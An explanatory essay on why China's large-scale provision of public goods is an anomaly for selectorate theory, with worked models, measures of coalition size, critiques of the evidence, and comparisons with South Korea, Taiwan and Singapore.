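# China's large-scale public goods provision as an anomaly for selectorate theory

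## The theory and what it predicts for China

Selectorate theory is an account of how rulers keep power and how their methods affect the people they govern. The political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out in full in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their central claim is that a government's behaviour depends above all on how many supporters the ruler needs. Rulers who need only a few can pay each of them well, so they have little reason to spend money on goods that benefit everyone. If they need millions, they cannot afford to bribe them all and do better by providing schools, clean water and honest courts.

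China fits this account poorly. A small elite within the Chinese Communist Party chooses the country's leaders, and no national election can remove them. Yet since the late 1970s the Chinese state has built roads and railways on an enormous scale, cut poverty, extended health insurance to most of the population and cleaned much of its air. The theory may be wrong about small elites, the group that Chinese leaders depend on may be larger than it looks, or these goods may have served that group in a way that is easy to miss. Which explanation is right also matters for artificial intelligence (AI). Preventing large-scale harm from AI would protect everybody, so a government that neglects public goods in general would have little reason to provide this one.

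### Rulers, challengers and the people they need

The theory describes every political system, whether democracy, monarchy or dictatorship, by the size of two groups. The selectorate (S) is everyone who has a formal say in choosing the ruler. Its members have a chance of joining the winning coalition (W), the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine how many votes make a winning coalition. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) suggests that party membership can admit a person to the selectorate in a single-party state.

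In the compact version of the model in their article, the ruler has a sum of revenue to spend each round. She names the members of her coalition and offers them a mixture of public goods, which reach everyone, and private goods, such as contracts, bribes and monopolies, which she can reserve for supporters. A challenger then names his own coalition and makes a rival offer. He takes office only if he draws away enough of the ruler's supporters to break her coalition and assembles one of the required size himself. The ruler keeps any revenue she does not need to spend on retaining her supporters, for her own projects or as a reserve for bad years.

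The 2003 book adds a tax rate, which the ruler sets. People who find it too high work less, which leaves her less to tax. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that this is the only way people outside the selectorate can influence the ruler in the book's core model, since they cannot vote, defect or rebel.

An example from the 2002 article shows how the size of the coalition can change a ruler's choice even when her motives and the public good's value to the population stay the same. A ruler has $1,000, which would buy a public good worth $20 to every person in the country. If she needs 10 supporters, she can instead give each of them $100, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs 100, the cash comes to $10 each, and they will prefer the public good. At 50 supporters, the two options are worth the same to each of them.

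The model reaches this result under the strong simplifying assumptions that every member of the selectorate has the same tastes and every member of the coalition receives the same private payment. Critics have replied that who is in the coalition may matter as much as its size.

### A worked example

Real rulers provide both public and private goods. An illustration simpler than the book's own equations shows how the mix changes. Suppose a supporter's welfare is √x + √g, where x is the quantity of the public good and g is the private payment to each supporter. The square roots mean that each additional unit of either good adds less welfare than the one before. A unit of the public good costs p, however many people benefit from it. The ruler pays g to each of W supporters, so total spending is px + Wg.

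The leader wants to keep her supporters content as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, the last yuan spent on the public good adds as much to a supporter's welfare as the last yuan spent on private payments. Otherwise, she could save money by shifting spending towards whichever adds more. A yuan buys 1/p of a unit of the public good, or gives each of the W supporters a payment of 1/W yuan. Setting the two welfare gains equal gives √g/√x = W/p, so the public good takes a share of W/(W + p) of all spending.

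With p at 1,000,000, a ruler with 100,000 supporters puts 9% of her spending into the public good. The share rises to 50% with 1,000,000 supporters and 91% with 10,000,000. The units are arbitrary and the figures describe no actual country, but even the small-coalition ruler in this example provides some of the public good. Her supporters also drink the water and use the roads, so she buys a little for their sake, and everyone else benefits too. The theory therefore predicts little provision rather than none, which makes it harder to call a country an exception.

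As the theory predicts, the four authors' statistical work across countries found that larger coalitions were associated with more public spending on education and health, more childhood immunisation, longer lives, better access to clean water and faster growth. Other scholars dispute how much of this comes from coalition size itself.

### Why a large selectorate makes supporters loyal

The selectorate matters because a supporter who deserts the ruler takes a risk. The challenger can promise her a large reward for helping him into office, but he cannot commit in advance to including her in the coalition he chooses once there. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors model this with "affinity", a leader's personal or ideological liking for a member of the selectorate, or a member's for the leader. Everyone knows whom the present ruler likes, but nobody learns whom the challenger likes until he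 has won. Beforehand, each defector therefore has the same chance of a lasting place in the new coalition as anyone else in the selectorate, which is W/S.

A supporter who stays receives √x + √g in every period. One who defects receives the challenger's best offer once, paid for with the entire revenue of the state, and after that she can count only on √x + (W/S)√g. She keeps the public good whatever happens, since nobody can take it from her, but she keeps the private payment only with probability W/S. If δ is the weight that people give to the next period relative to this one, the ruler survives as long as

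(√x + √g)/(1 − δ) ≥ best offer + [δ/(1 − δ)] × [√x + (W/S)√g].

When S is large relative to W, the right-hand side shrinks and the ruler can keep her supporters while spending less on them. The Soviet Union is a familiar example. Under the tsars, only aristocrats could hold high office. The communists opened it to people of any birth, including Nikita Khrushchev, who came from a peasant family. Stalin's subordinates therefore knew that many others could replace them, and they were submissive.

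The table below puts the worked example into this condition, with δ at one half.

| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | Public good, share of spending | Spending needed, share of revenue | Public good, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 9% | 47% | 4.3% |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 9% | 30% | 2.8% |
| 100,000 | 100,000,000 | 9% | 27% | 2.5% |
| 10,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 91% | 85% | 78% |

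With the coalition fixed at 100,000, a larger selectorate lowers the total the ruler must spend, so she keeps more of the revenue and less of it reaches the public. The mix of public and private goods stays the same, though with other welfare functions it could change slightly as the total falls. Only a larger coalition reverses the fall in spending.

The Communist Party has about 100 million members, and the theory implies that such a large selectorate makes China's public goods harder to explain. If all those members could in principle join the coalition but very few are in it, each insider is easy to replace. Gallagher and Hanson quote a passage from the 2003 book according to which leaders survive longest with a small coalition and a large selectorate, and in those conditions do the least for most of the people they rule.

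### The threat of revolution

In the original model, people outside the selectorate never revolt. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2008) adds this possibility by having the ruler face a revolutionary as well as a challenger from inside the system. The revolutionary promises to replace the regime with one that depends on the support of half the population. Ordinary people compare what they get now with what they would get after a successful revolt. They rebel if the gain, multiplied by the chance of success, outweighs the burden of taking part.

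Public goods affect this calculation in two ways. They make people better off under the existing regime, which weakens the wish to revolt. But some, such as free speech, a free press, freedom of assembly and open government, also help people to organise, which makes a revolt more likely to succeed. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call these core public goods, though "coordination goods" is a more descriptive name.

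A ruler under threat can therefore either expand public goods until people no longer want to rebel or cut them until a rebellion would fail. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith work through a numerical case with 10,000 residents, all of them in the selectorate. With a coalition below 39 people, the ruler provides so few public goods that the discontented cannot organise. With one above 662, she provides so many that few people are discontented. If the coalition is between 39 and 494, she does best by cutting public goods to the level that a coalition of 39 would have produced. Between 494 and 662, she does best by raising them to the level that goes with 662. Cutting public goods also lets her spend less on keeping her supporters' loyalty, because they have more to lose by deserting when more of their rewards are private.

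So when a leader depends on a small coalition, fear of the masses leads to even fewer public goods, at least if the coalition is within the range of sizes where revolt is a danger. Taken at face value, the extension gives China's rulers no reason to respond to unrest by building hospitals.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that public goods are a single quantity, which includes both vaccination programmes and a free press. A ruler who wants less of one must accept less of the other. Gallagher and Hanson's main objection to the extension is that this assumption rules out a government that represses its opponents while raising everyone else's living standards. They conclude that the theory predicts communist countries in general should look like North Korea, with a narrow, repressive elite and little improvement in ordinary people's welfare.

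Bueno de Mesquita and Smith were aware of this difficulty. They write that public health is valuable to citizens and good for the economy but does little to help anyone organise a mass movement. Their statistical tests concern only goods that help people organise, measured by an index that combines a civil liberties score, radios per head, the number of general strikes and whether a government reports its tax revenue. Among countries with the smallest coalitions and rising unrest, additional oil revenue or foreign aid worth 10% of national income was associated with a fall in this index of about a fifth of a standard deviation over five years. In a footnote they report that health measures do not depend as strongly on such income. Their evidence thus supports the claim that threatened autocrats restrict speech and assembly, but not the model's implication that they also close clinics. A companion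 article, *Leader Survival, Revolutions, and the Nature of Government Finance*, likewise gives freedom of assembly, transparency and a free press as examples of the goods that rulers cut.

Income from oil and aid reaches the ruler whether or not her people are productive, which makes cutting public goods more attractive. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that governments without such income tend to answer revolutionary pressure by providing more public goods and by democratising. China imports most of its oil and relies mainly on what its own economy produces, so one could read the extension as predicting more public goods there. But those goods would include a freer press, and the coalition would also widen. The later *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) predicts that leaders who fear the masses more than a coup will enlarge the winning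 coalition, and that leaders who fear a coup more will shrink it. None of these versions predicts that a ruler under threat will give people better services and fewer freedoms.

### Separating welfare from coordination

Bueno de Mesquita, one of the theory's founders, had already described such a ruler. In *Development and Democracy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay, he and Downs (2005) try to explain why economic growth so often fails to bring democracy. They define coordination goods as public goods that strongly affect opponents' ability to organise but have relatively little effect on economic growth. They list four kinds: political rights such as free speech and peaceful demonstration, broader human rights such as freedom from arbitrary arrest, press freedom, and accessible higher education. Public transport, primary education, health care and national defence fall outside the category because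 restricting them damages the economy and angers the public.

A government that can distinguish coordination goods, such as a free press and civil liberties, from other public goods need not choose between poverty and political danger. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs examined about 150 countries between 1970 and 1999 and found that autocrats suppress coordination goods much more consistently than other public goods. Allowing a free press and civil liberties was associated with a fall of about 15 to 20 percent in an autocratic government's chance of surviving another year. That figure may overstate the effect of press freedom, since a government already losing power may be less able to control the newspapers. Other public goods either made no difference to survival or improved it. Their examples of autocracies providing such goods include Fidel Castro's expansion of health care in Cuba and the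 high literacy rate that North Korea reports. They call China "emblematic" of growth without liberalisation, and cite its blocking of Google's English-language news service and the censorship of words such as "freedom" on Microsoft's blogging software.

This describes China much better than the one-good model does, but it shows only that a ruler has little to fear from building clinics, not that she will want to pay for them. The argument from price still applies, because a ruler with a small coalition could give her supporters the money in cash instead of spending it on a clinic for villagers. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs answer partly that growth fills the treasury, satisfies the power brokers and the military, and leaves citizens more content for a time. That explains spending on schools and ports fairly well, but it explains pensions for elderly farmers much less well.

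### The Chinese party-state

Applying the theory to China requires knowing how its leaders are chosen. The Communist Party governs through a hierarchy that runs alongside the state and controls it. The Politburo, about two dozen people led by the party's general secretary, is at the top, and its smaller Standing Committee handles the most important decisions. The Politburo formally answers to the Central Committee, which has around 200 full members, most of them ministers, provincial leaders, generals and senior party officials. A party congress, held every five years, elects the Central Committee, which then elects the general secretary and the Politburo. In practice, the top leaders settle most of the names before anyone votes.

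The cadres, officials whom the party appoints and manages, rank below them. They run provinces, cities, counties, ministries, state-owned companies, universities and hospitals. Higher-level party committees choose them and decide whether to promote them. A county leader who wants to become a city leader has to satisfy the city's party committee, and the county's residents have no vote. The other hundred million or so ordinary party members have little direct influence on these decisions, though membership is the usual way into an official career.

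Appointing officials from above gives the leadership many private goods to distribute. A post is itself a private good, and it may bring influence over land, licences, loans and construction contracts. A leader can reserve all of these for people who are useful to him. The winning coalition is a very small part of a population of 1.4 billion, whether it is defined as the Politburo, the Central Committee or some wider circle of officials. On a straightforward reading of the theory, the Chinese state should spend heavily on those officials and their associates and little on everyone else, and its leaders should stay in office for a long time.

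### What would count as an anomaly

Several kinds of Chinese achievement are compatible with that prediction, so a long list of achievements does not refute it. The simplest kind comes from rising income. In the worked example, a ruler whose revenue grows tenfold will buy ten times as much of the public good while still putting only 9% of her spending into it. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and their colleagues are not surprised that richer societies enjoy more of everything. China has become far richer since 1978, so a rise in the number of clinics is little evidence against the theory. It is more useful to look at the share of China's resources that goes to broad goods, or to compare China with other countries that have small coalitions and similar incomes.

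Some public goods also pay for themselves. The 2008 extension accounts for this by subtracting the additional tax revenue a public good brings in from its price. Suppose a unit in the worked example still costs 1,000,000 but returns 950,000 in taxes. Its net price is then 50,000, and a ruler with only 100,000 supporters will put two thirds of her net spending into it, up from 9%. With hundreds of millions of taxpayers, even a modest gain in each person's output can bring in a lot of revenue. A greedy ruler may therefore build a railway to a busy port for the revenue it generates.

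Other benefits cost the state little. When a government lets farmers sell their surplus, millions of people may escape poverty without much public spending, so the coalition gives up less than it would for a spending programme that reached as many people. Many projects also provide both public and private goods. The 2002 article gives the example of defence, which protects everybody but also enriches contractors. How much they gain depends on whether the government holds an open tender or rewards its friends. A motorway can serve the public too, but for the officials who award the contracts it can be mainly a source of private income.

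Only some of the Chinese government's successes are therefore anomalies for selectorate theory. To count as one, a success must be a broad good that reaches people who have no part in choosing the ruler, and the state must fund it with resources the coalition could have taken as private benefits. The state must also lose money or output by providing it, even after counting the revenue, contracts and personal use that coalition members get from it. A port that raises revenue for the state is a weak candidate, while a pension for farmers past working age is a strong one, since they will never repay it in taxes and the same money could have gone to officials.

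## How large China's coalition is

Whether a pension for farmers is an anomaly depends on how few people China's leaders need to stay in power. The definition of the winning coalition is clear enough, but nobody can look up its members, and attempts to measure its size disagree widely. One index puts China in the middle of the global scale, and its replacement must put China near the bottom. A measure of a closely related idea ranks China above the average democracy.

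### The 2003 index

For their 2003 book, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors did not count supporters. They inferred the size of the coalition from a country's institutions, giving one point for each of four conditions and dividing the total by four, so that W runs from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, set out the rules. For China they work out like this:

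| Component | Condition for a point | China |
|---|---|---|
| Regime type | The government is not military | 1: a civilian party controls the army |
| Competitiveness of executive recruitment | The ruler does not inherit office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election | 0: the leadership agrees on a single candidate in advance |
| Openness of executive recruitment | People outside a ruling family can reach the top | 1: no family has a hereditary claim |
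| Competitiveness of participation | Parties compete for power | 0: no party may challenge the Communist Party |

China's W is therefore 0.5. The score for S depends only on how a country forms its legislature: 0 where there is none, 0.5 for an appointed one and 1 for an elected one. Lower-level congresses elect China's National People's Congress, so S is 1, even though the party closely controls the elections.

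These are index scores, so 0.5 does not mean half the population. The ranking is also odd, because it places China midway between the most autocratic and the most democratic countries for having civilian rulers who did not inherit their posts. Gallagher and Hanson found that China, Vietnam and North Korea have identical scores that stay constant for nearly all the period in the data, even though China moved from collective farms to export factories in that time and North Korea did not. Hanson and Gallagher (2012), in *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, write that such estimates "require a leap of faith". They see no evidence linking the turn to markets in China or Vietnam to a change in either score.

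The index also produces impossible results. A winning coalition is by definition part of the selectorate, yet Bormann and his co-authors find that W is larger than S in 1,513 of 12,459 cases. They propose to measure W as the population share of the ethnic groups represented in the government. That avoids the contradiction, but it would give China a coalition of more than 90% of the population, the share of the Han Chinese, who dominate the government. Most Chinese people without political power are also Han, so ethnicity is a poor guide to who belongs to the coalition.

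### The dispute over the evidence

The statistical results in the 2003 book rest on this index, and Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, argue that most of the important ones do not hold up. W and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8, so a study has to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy in general. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part of the score that W and S did not predict. Everything that coalition size and democracy had in common therefore counted as an effect of coalition size. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for W is the same as if the researchers had left democracy out.

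In the original regressions, going from the smallest coalition to the largest raises government spending by 2.3% of national income, but in the corrected ones, which use the actual democracy and income figures, it lowers spending by 4.5%. Of the 70 estimates checked, 28 lost statistical significance and five became significant in the wrong direction. The original regressions had understated a few effects, including those on the number of doctors and immunity to measles.

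Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting the criticism of the method but rejecting the conclusion. In new tests that control for the elements of democracy that W leaves out, W had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public and private goods.

The two sides control for different things. W takes most of its components from Polity, a standard democracy score, so controlling for democracy as a whole also controls for much of W. Clarke and Stone ran diagnostics and concluded that this overlap did not spoil their estimates. Supporters of the theory can still object that, if coalition size is what makes democracy work, it makes little sense to hold democracy constant when estimating the effect of coalition size. Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) also criticizes the evidence, and Hanson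 and Gallagher cite it on the difficulty of measuring the two concepts at all.

According to the 2003 book, the largest coalitions add nearly 13.5 years to life expectancy compared with the smallest. Clarke and Stone consider that figure more than four times too large, which would make the difference less than three and a half years. If they are right, a small coalition lowers life expectancy fairly little, and China's long life expectancy is not much of an anomaly.

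### The 2022 measure

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old index with one that draws on V-Dem, a large project in which country experts rate political institutions. It has four components:

- the autonomy of the body that oversees elections
- the autonomy of opposition parties
- the barriers to forming a party
- whether succession is closed, meaning that it runs within a royal family, the military or a single party

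As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith explain in their article on institutional change, they express each component in standard deviations from its average across all countries and years. They then take the mean of the four, w, and rescale it so that it runs from 0 to 1:

W = (w − lowest w)/(highest w − lowest w)

China's new score must be close to zero, because the party supervises elections, the eight small parties it permits accept its leadership, nobody may found a rival party, and the next leader always comes from within the party. The score thus falls from the middle of the scale almost to the bottom without any change in China's government. This also affects predictions of stability, since Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expect revolutions and coups mainly in countries with middling coalitions. The old score would place China among the most fragile systems and the new one among the safest.

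To test the measure, they compared how well it and eight widely used indicators of regime type accounted for 30 measures of government policy. The new W generally did best, even among non-democracies alone. That result is more relevant to China than the earlier ones because it leaves out the obvious differences between dictatorship and democracy. But even when a measure fits the general pattern well, individual countries can fall far from it.

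It is hard to say how far China departs from the pattern. Its people are healthy for their income, with a life expectancy of about 78 years, close to that of the United States, which is several times richer. Comparing China with countries that have a similarly low W is harder, because few of them are middle-income. The closest matches are probably Vietnam, Laos and Cuba, all communist states, while the Gulf monarchies are less comparable because they rely on oil revenue. Cuba also has far better health than its income would suggest. China may therefore be unusual among small-coalition countries but fairly ordinary among communist ones.

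Adjusting for income also favours the theory, because a comparison between countries of equal income leaves out how they reached that income. The theory predicts that small coalitions keep countries poor, so China's growth itself needs explaining.

### The groups that keep the regime in power

In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) instead surveyed about 1,000 experts on which social groups support each regime and how large these groups are. A group counts only if the regime would be substantially more likely to lose power without it. The experts chose among five sizes, from about 1% of the population or less to more than 30%, and a statistical model turned their answers into a single scale.

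Democracies average 1.4 on that scale and autocracies −0.6, though autocracies with a dominant party average 0.9. China in the 2000s scores about 1.7, and Knutsen and colleagues present it as a classic case of a large coalition. Only 6% of autocracies score above 1.6, the median for democracies. The data end in 2020.

Knutsen and colleagues measure support for a regime, meaning the rules by which a country selects its leaders. A group can belong to this coalition without having any say in who those leaders are, so this is not a measure of W. If it were, most of the puzzle would disappear. Suppose Chinese farmers count because the party could not survive if they turned against it. Their influence would then come from the danger of revolt, which selectorate theory treats separately from the winning coalition. Adding them to W would make the theory fit China, but only by merging its explanation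 with the rival one.

The scores may also be partly circular. An expert who sees a government raising farmers' incomes may well conclude that it depends on farmers. The score would then partly reflect the provision it is meant to explain. Knutsen and colleagues warn that some experts may have confused the regime's supporters with the leader's, and found the ratings less reliable for autocracies than for democracies.

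Still, this kind of support seems to matter. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, report that regimes with larger and more diverse support coalitions last longer, even among autocracies alone. A larger coalition appears to reduce the risk of overthrow by popular uprising but not by military coup. In selectorate theory, by contrast, leaders last longest with a small coalition. Both could be true, since a party can replace its leader and stay in power. If so, Chinese officials who care about the party's survival as well as their own have a reason to provide for people who have no vote on the general secretary.

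### Counting the candidates

In principle, one can also count the members of the winning coalition. The table lists the main candidates for the coalition. Its last column uses the formula from the worked example, W/(W + p), with the price p set at 1,000,000. Since that price is arbitrary, only the differences between rows are meaningful.

| Candidate | Approximate size | Share of the population | Public good, share of spending |
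|---|---|---|---|
| Politburo Standing Committee | 7 | 1 in 200 million | 0.0007% |
| Politburo, as appointed in 2022 | 24 | 1 in 58 million | 0.002% |
| Central Committee, full members | 205 | 1 in 7 million | 0.02% |
| Senior officials and generals | 5,000 (a round figure) | 1 in 280,000 | 0.5% |
| The entire armed forces | 2 million | 1 in 700 | 67% |
| All party members | 100 million | 1 in 14 | 99% |
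| All adults | 1.1 billion | 4 in 5 | 99.9% |

The predicted share rises from almost zero in the fourth row to almost 100 percent in the sixth. Nobody seriously argues that 100 million party members, or two million soldiers as individuals, decide whether a general secretary stays in office, so the plausible coalitions are all in the first four rows.

Of these, the Central Committee has the longest scholarly history. The political scientist Susan Shirk put it at the centre of *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993), and Hanson and Gallagher trace the theory's concept of a selectorate to her book. She describes a system of "reciprocal accountability", in which the top leaders appoint the officials who fill the Central Committee, and the Central Committee in turn chooses the top leaders. In Gallagher and Hanson's summary, reformist leaders used this system by giving provinces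 and state-owned companies contracts over revenue and profits that benefited local officials, who then helped to outweigh the hardliners and the central bureaucracy.

Using Shirk's selectorate in the worked example strengthens the insiders without benefiting the public. A majority of its 205 members is 103, so W/S is about one half. When public spending is negligible and δ is one half, the leader must spend 1/(2 − W/S)² of revenue to keep his supporters. This is about 45%, compared with 25% if the selectorate is the whole party. But with only 103 people to satisfy, he spends nearly all of that money on private goods.

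Dali Yang, another specialist in Chinese politics, objected that Shirk neglects the party elders and the army and concentrates too much on economic policy. The removal of two general secretaries supports his point about the elders. Deng Xiaoping, who never held the party's top post, and other elders forced out Hu Yaobang in 1987 and Zhao Ziyang in 1989, and the Central Committee only confirmed their decisions.

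Gallagher and Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) that the concepts of selectorate and winning coalition are of doubtful use where formal rules for changing leaders are absent or do not decide the outcome. China has formal rules, but the real bargaining comes before the vote, and outsiders often learn whose support mattered only when a leader falls. Inferring a large coalition from generous policies would make the theory impossible to refute. Not knowing exactly who belongs to the coalition matters less for judging its size, because every group that could plausibly remove a general secretary is tiny compared with the population.

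### The effect of Xi Jinping's rise

Xi Jinping, general secretary since 2012, has probably made the coalition smaller still. His anti-corruption campaign removed rivals along with many corrupt officials. In 2018 the legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader with allies filling the Standing Committee. In 2025 the party expelled He Weidong, a Politburo member and one of the country's most senior generals.

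Purges would fit the prediction that leaders who fear a coup shrink their coalitions, but they do not prove that W has fallen. A leader with plenty of replacements can dismiss his supporters one at a time while still needing as many of them as before. Neither the old index nor the new one could show much of a fall in W, however, because China already had no independent parties, contested elections or succession outside the party when Xi took office.

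If the coalition has shrunk, the theory predicts that public goods provision suffered. Yet the campaign against smog and the final drive against extreme poverty both came after 2012. The theory allows for this, since a leader may spend the revenue he keeps for himself on clean air. But then his preferences would explain the spending, and the size of his coalition would explain only why he was free to spend the money as he liked.

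### Does China's population make its coalition large?

The model's predictions depend on the number of supporters, not their share of the population. A defender of the theory could therefore argue that even a narrow elite in a country as populous as China contains many people.

Suppose the coalition is 1% of the population and p is 1,000,000. In a country of 1.4 billion people, the coalition has 14 million members and public goods take 93% of spending. In a country of 5 million, the coalition has 50,000 members and public goods take 5%. China would then devote a far larger share of spending to public goods than a small dictatorship simply because it has more people.

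This assumes that a unit of the public good costs the same in both countries. That is about right for a weather satellite or for developing a vaccine, since the cost hardly depends on how many people benefit. But clinics, schools and pensions cost more when more people use them. If p rises in proportion to population, it reaches 280 million in the larger country, and the public share there falls back to 5%. If p rises with the square root of population, the share is about 46%.

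One percent of the population, or 14 million people, is also a high estimate of the coalition's size. It equals about one in seven party members, far more than could take part in removing a leader. If the coalition is instead the 5,000 senior officials and generals in the table, public goods would make up only 0.5% of spending, even at the fixed price.

The regressions that Clarke and Stone reran include population, so they allow a rough check of whether the absolute number of supporters is what matters. If it is, larger countries should spend more, since larger coalitions are more expensive to keep loyal in the theory. But the regressions imply that, at the same index scores and income, the government of a country of 1.4 billion would spend about 11 percentage points less of national income than that of a country of 5 million. The check is weak because total spending includes private goods,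 and because a large country can spread the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers.

China's size may well help explain its satellites and vaccine research, but not a farmers' pension, because the pension's cost rises with every farmer who reaches old age.

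## South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore under authoritarian rule

Narrow elites in South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore provided a great deal for the general population before China's did. Generals who had seized power in coups ruled South Korea for most of the years between 1961 and 1987. The Nationalist Party kept Taiwan under martial law from 1949 to 1987, and Taiwanese voters first elected their president directly in 1996. In Singapore, the People's Action Party (PAP) has won every general election since 1959, helped by its control of the media, favourable constituency boundaries and lawsuits against opponents.

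| Place | What the government did | Approximate result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Land reform from 1950, with a limit of about three hectares per owner | Tenants farmed 65% of the land in 1945 and 8% in 1951 |
| South Korea | Near-universal primary schooling by 1960, followed by many more secondary schools | Secondary enrolment rose from 27% in 1960 to 90% in the mid-1980s |
| South Korea | Vaccination, family planning and rural health centres from the 1960s | Life expectancy rose from 55 in 1960 to 70 in 1987 |
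| Taiwan | A ceiling on farm rents in 1949 and compulsory sale of landlords' land to tenants in 1953 | The share of farmland under tenancy fell from 40% to less than 20% |
| Taiwan | Malaria eradication by 1965 and nine years of free schooling from 1968 | Life expectancy rose from below 60 in the early 1950s to 72 in the early 1980s |
| Singapore | A public housing board, founded in 1960 | The share of people in government-built flats rose from 9% in 1960 to 86% in 1997 |

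Land reform does not count against selectorate theory, because farmland is a private good, even when a government gives it to millions of people, and the landlords who lost it were mostly outside the coalition. Taiwan's Nationalists had arrived from the mainland and owned little land on the island. In Korea, a legislature elected in 1948 passed the reform, and the American occupation had already begun selling land that Japanese owners had left behind. Schooling is a better candidate for an anomaly, although it partly paid for itself because export factories needed workers who could read.

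Singapore's flats are partly a private good too. Residents buy them, and the government can favour some districts over others. *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) cites an account of the 1997 election in which the PAP threatened to withhold or delay housing improvements in districts that elected its opponents. A new vote-counting system let the government see how areas of about 5,000 voters had voted.

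### Threats from abroad and no oil

*Systemic Vulnerability and the Origins of Developmental States* (Doner, Ritchie and Slater, 2005) traces the capable bureaucracies of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore to a combination of pressures called systemic vulnerability. The rulers feared attack from abroad, so they needed money for defence. They also feared unrest at home, so they had to give workers and peasants something of value. With no oil or other major export commodity to pay for either, they could raise enough money only by making the population more productive.

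This would explain why the benefits were rural development and education, which raise output, instead of cash. It also explains why the governments kept building on them. They began with farming and import-replacing industries, then moved to cheap manufactured exports. When competition grew, cutting wages would have risked a political backlash, so they moved to more sophisticated products, which required better-trained workers and officials who could monitor firms' performance. Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines never faced all three pressures together, and on this account their rulers could stay in power without building such strong states.

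A shortage of money explains the export drives of the 1960s, when the United States was reducing its aid to South Korea and Taiwan, better than it explains the reforms of the 1950s. Both received a great deal of American aid in the 1950s, which eased the shortage while they were carrying out land reform and expanding primary schools. Aid alone cannot explain their success, however. *Behind the veil of institutions where politics matters* points out that Egypt and Pakistan were also favoured recipients and developed far less.

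### The revolution constraint

Doner, Ritchie and Slater treat unrest as one of several pressures, while the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson treat it as the main one. *Our Argument* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2006), a chapter of the same book, distinguishes de jure power, which political institutions confer, from de facto power, which comes from what a group can do by force. People without a vote can still have de facto power if they can organise a revolt. The danger of revolt limits how badly a ruler can treat them, and this limit is called the revolution constraint.

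In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite receives a share θ of national income, and a revolution would destroy a share µ of it. Citizens have 1 − θ now and would divide 1 − µ among themselves after a successful revolt. They therefore gain from revolting if

θ > µ.

Suppose the elite is 10% of the population and receives 50% of national income, and a revolution would destroy 40% of national income and leave the rest to the citizens. Citizens have 50% now and would have 60% after a revolution, so the elite must transfer 10% of national income to them to prevent one. If taxation wastes nothing, the elite can do this by taxing all incomes at 25% and dividing the revenue equally among everyone. Citizens then pay 12.5% of national income and receive 22.5%.

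If a revolution would destroy 60%, citizens would be worse off after it, so the elite concedes nothing. If it would destroy only 5%, citizens would get 95%, more than the 90% they would get under complete equality, so no concession can prevent the revolt.

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a greater danger of revolt can lead to larger concessions even when the elite stays small. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's extension of selectorate theory, a ruler in this position may cut public goods instead. The concessions in Acemoglu and Robinson's model are transfers of income, which do not help opponents organise.

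The rulers of South Korea and Taiwan had good reason to fear revolt. The Nationalists had just lost the mainland to a communist movement with millions of peasant supporters, and in 1947 they had put down an uprising on Taiwan. North Korea had distributed land to its peasants in 1946, so southern tenants knew what the communists were offering.

But people can organise a revolt only occasionally, and once the danger has passed, the elite may take its concessions back. Acemoglu and Robinson cite South Africa, whose government promised after the Soweto riots of 1976 to stop creating separate "homelands" for Africans, then created two more in the early 1980s. Land titles and schooling are harder to take back than a subsidy. That may have made them more convincing concessions, though it does not show that rulers chose them for that reason.

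### Who belongs to the coalition

Gallagher and Hanson apply the revolution constraint to East Asia, but add that what the ruler's supporters want matters at least as much as how many of them there are. In South Korea and Taiwan, a small alliance of officials and industrialists wanted rapid growth and backed policies that produced it, while the state tightly controlled labour.

Hanson and Gallagher compare these alliances with those in North Korea and in China under Mao Zedong. They argue that the capitalist coalitions were no larger than the communist ones but more diverse. Private business and technocrats who championed its interests had influence in the capitalist coalitions, and exporters benefited from a stable economy and a healthy, educated workforce. The communist coalitions consisted of party, government and military elites, whose interests lay in state-owned heavy industry. Land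 reform had also removed the traditional rural elites of South Korea and Taiwan, who might have resisted industrialisation.

A small change to the worked example shows how much preferences could matter. Suppose a supporter's welfare is a√x + √g, where a is the weight she gives to the public good. The public good's share of spending is then

a²W/(a²W + p).

With 100,000 supporters and p at 1,000,000, the share is 9% when a is 1 and 47% when a is 3. Tripling the weight has the same effect as making the coalition nine times as large. With 103 supporters, a majority of China's Central Committee, a would have to be nearly 100 for the share to reach one half. Preferences can therefore raise the share substantially in a coalition of middling size, but a tiny elite would need either an extraordinarily strong preference for public goods or a large financial interest in them to produce a high share.

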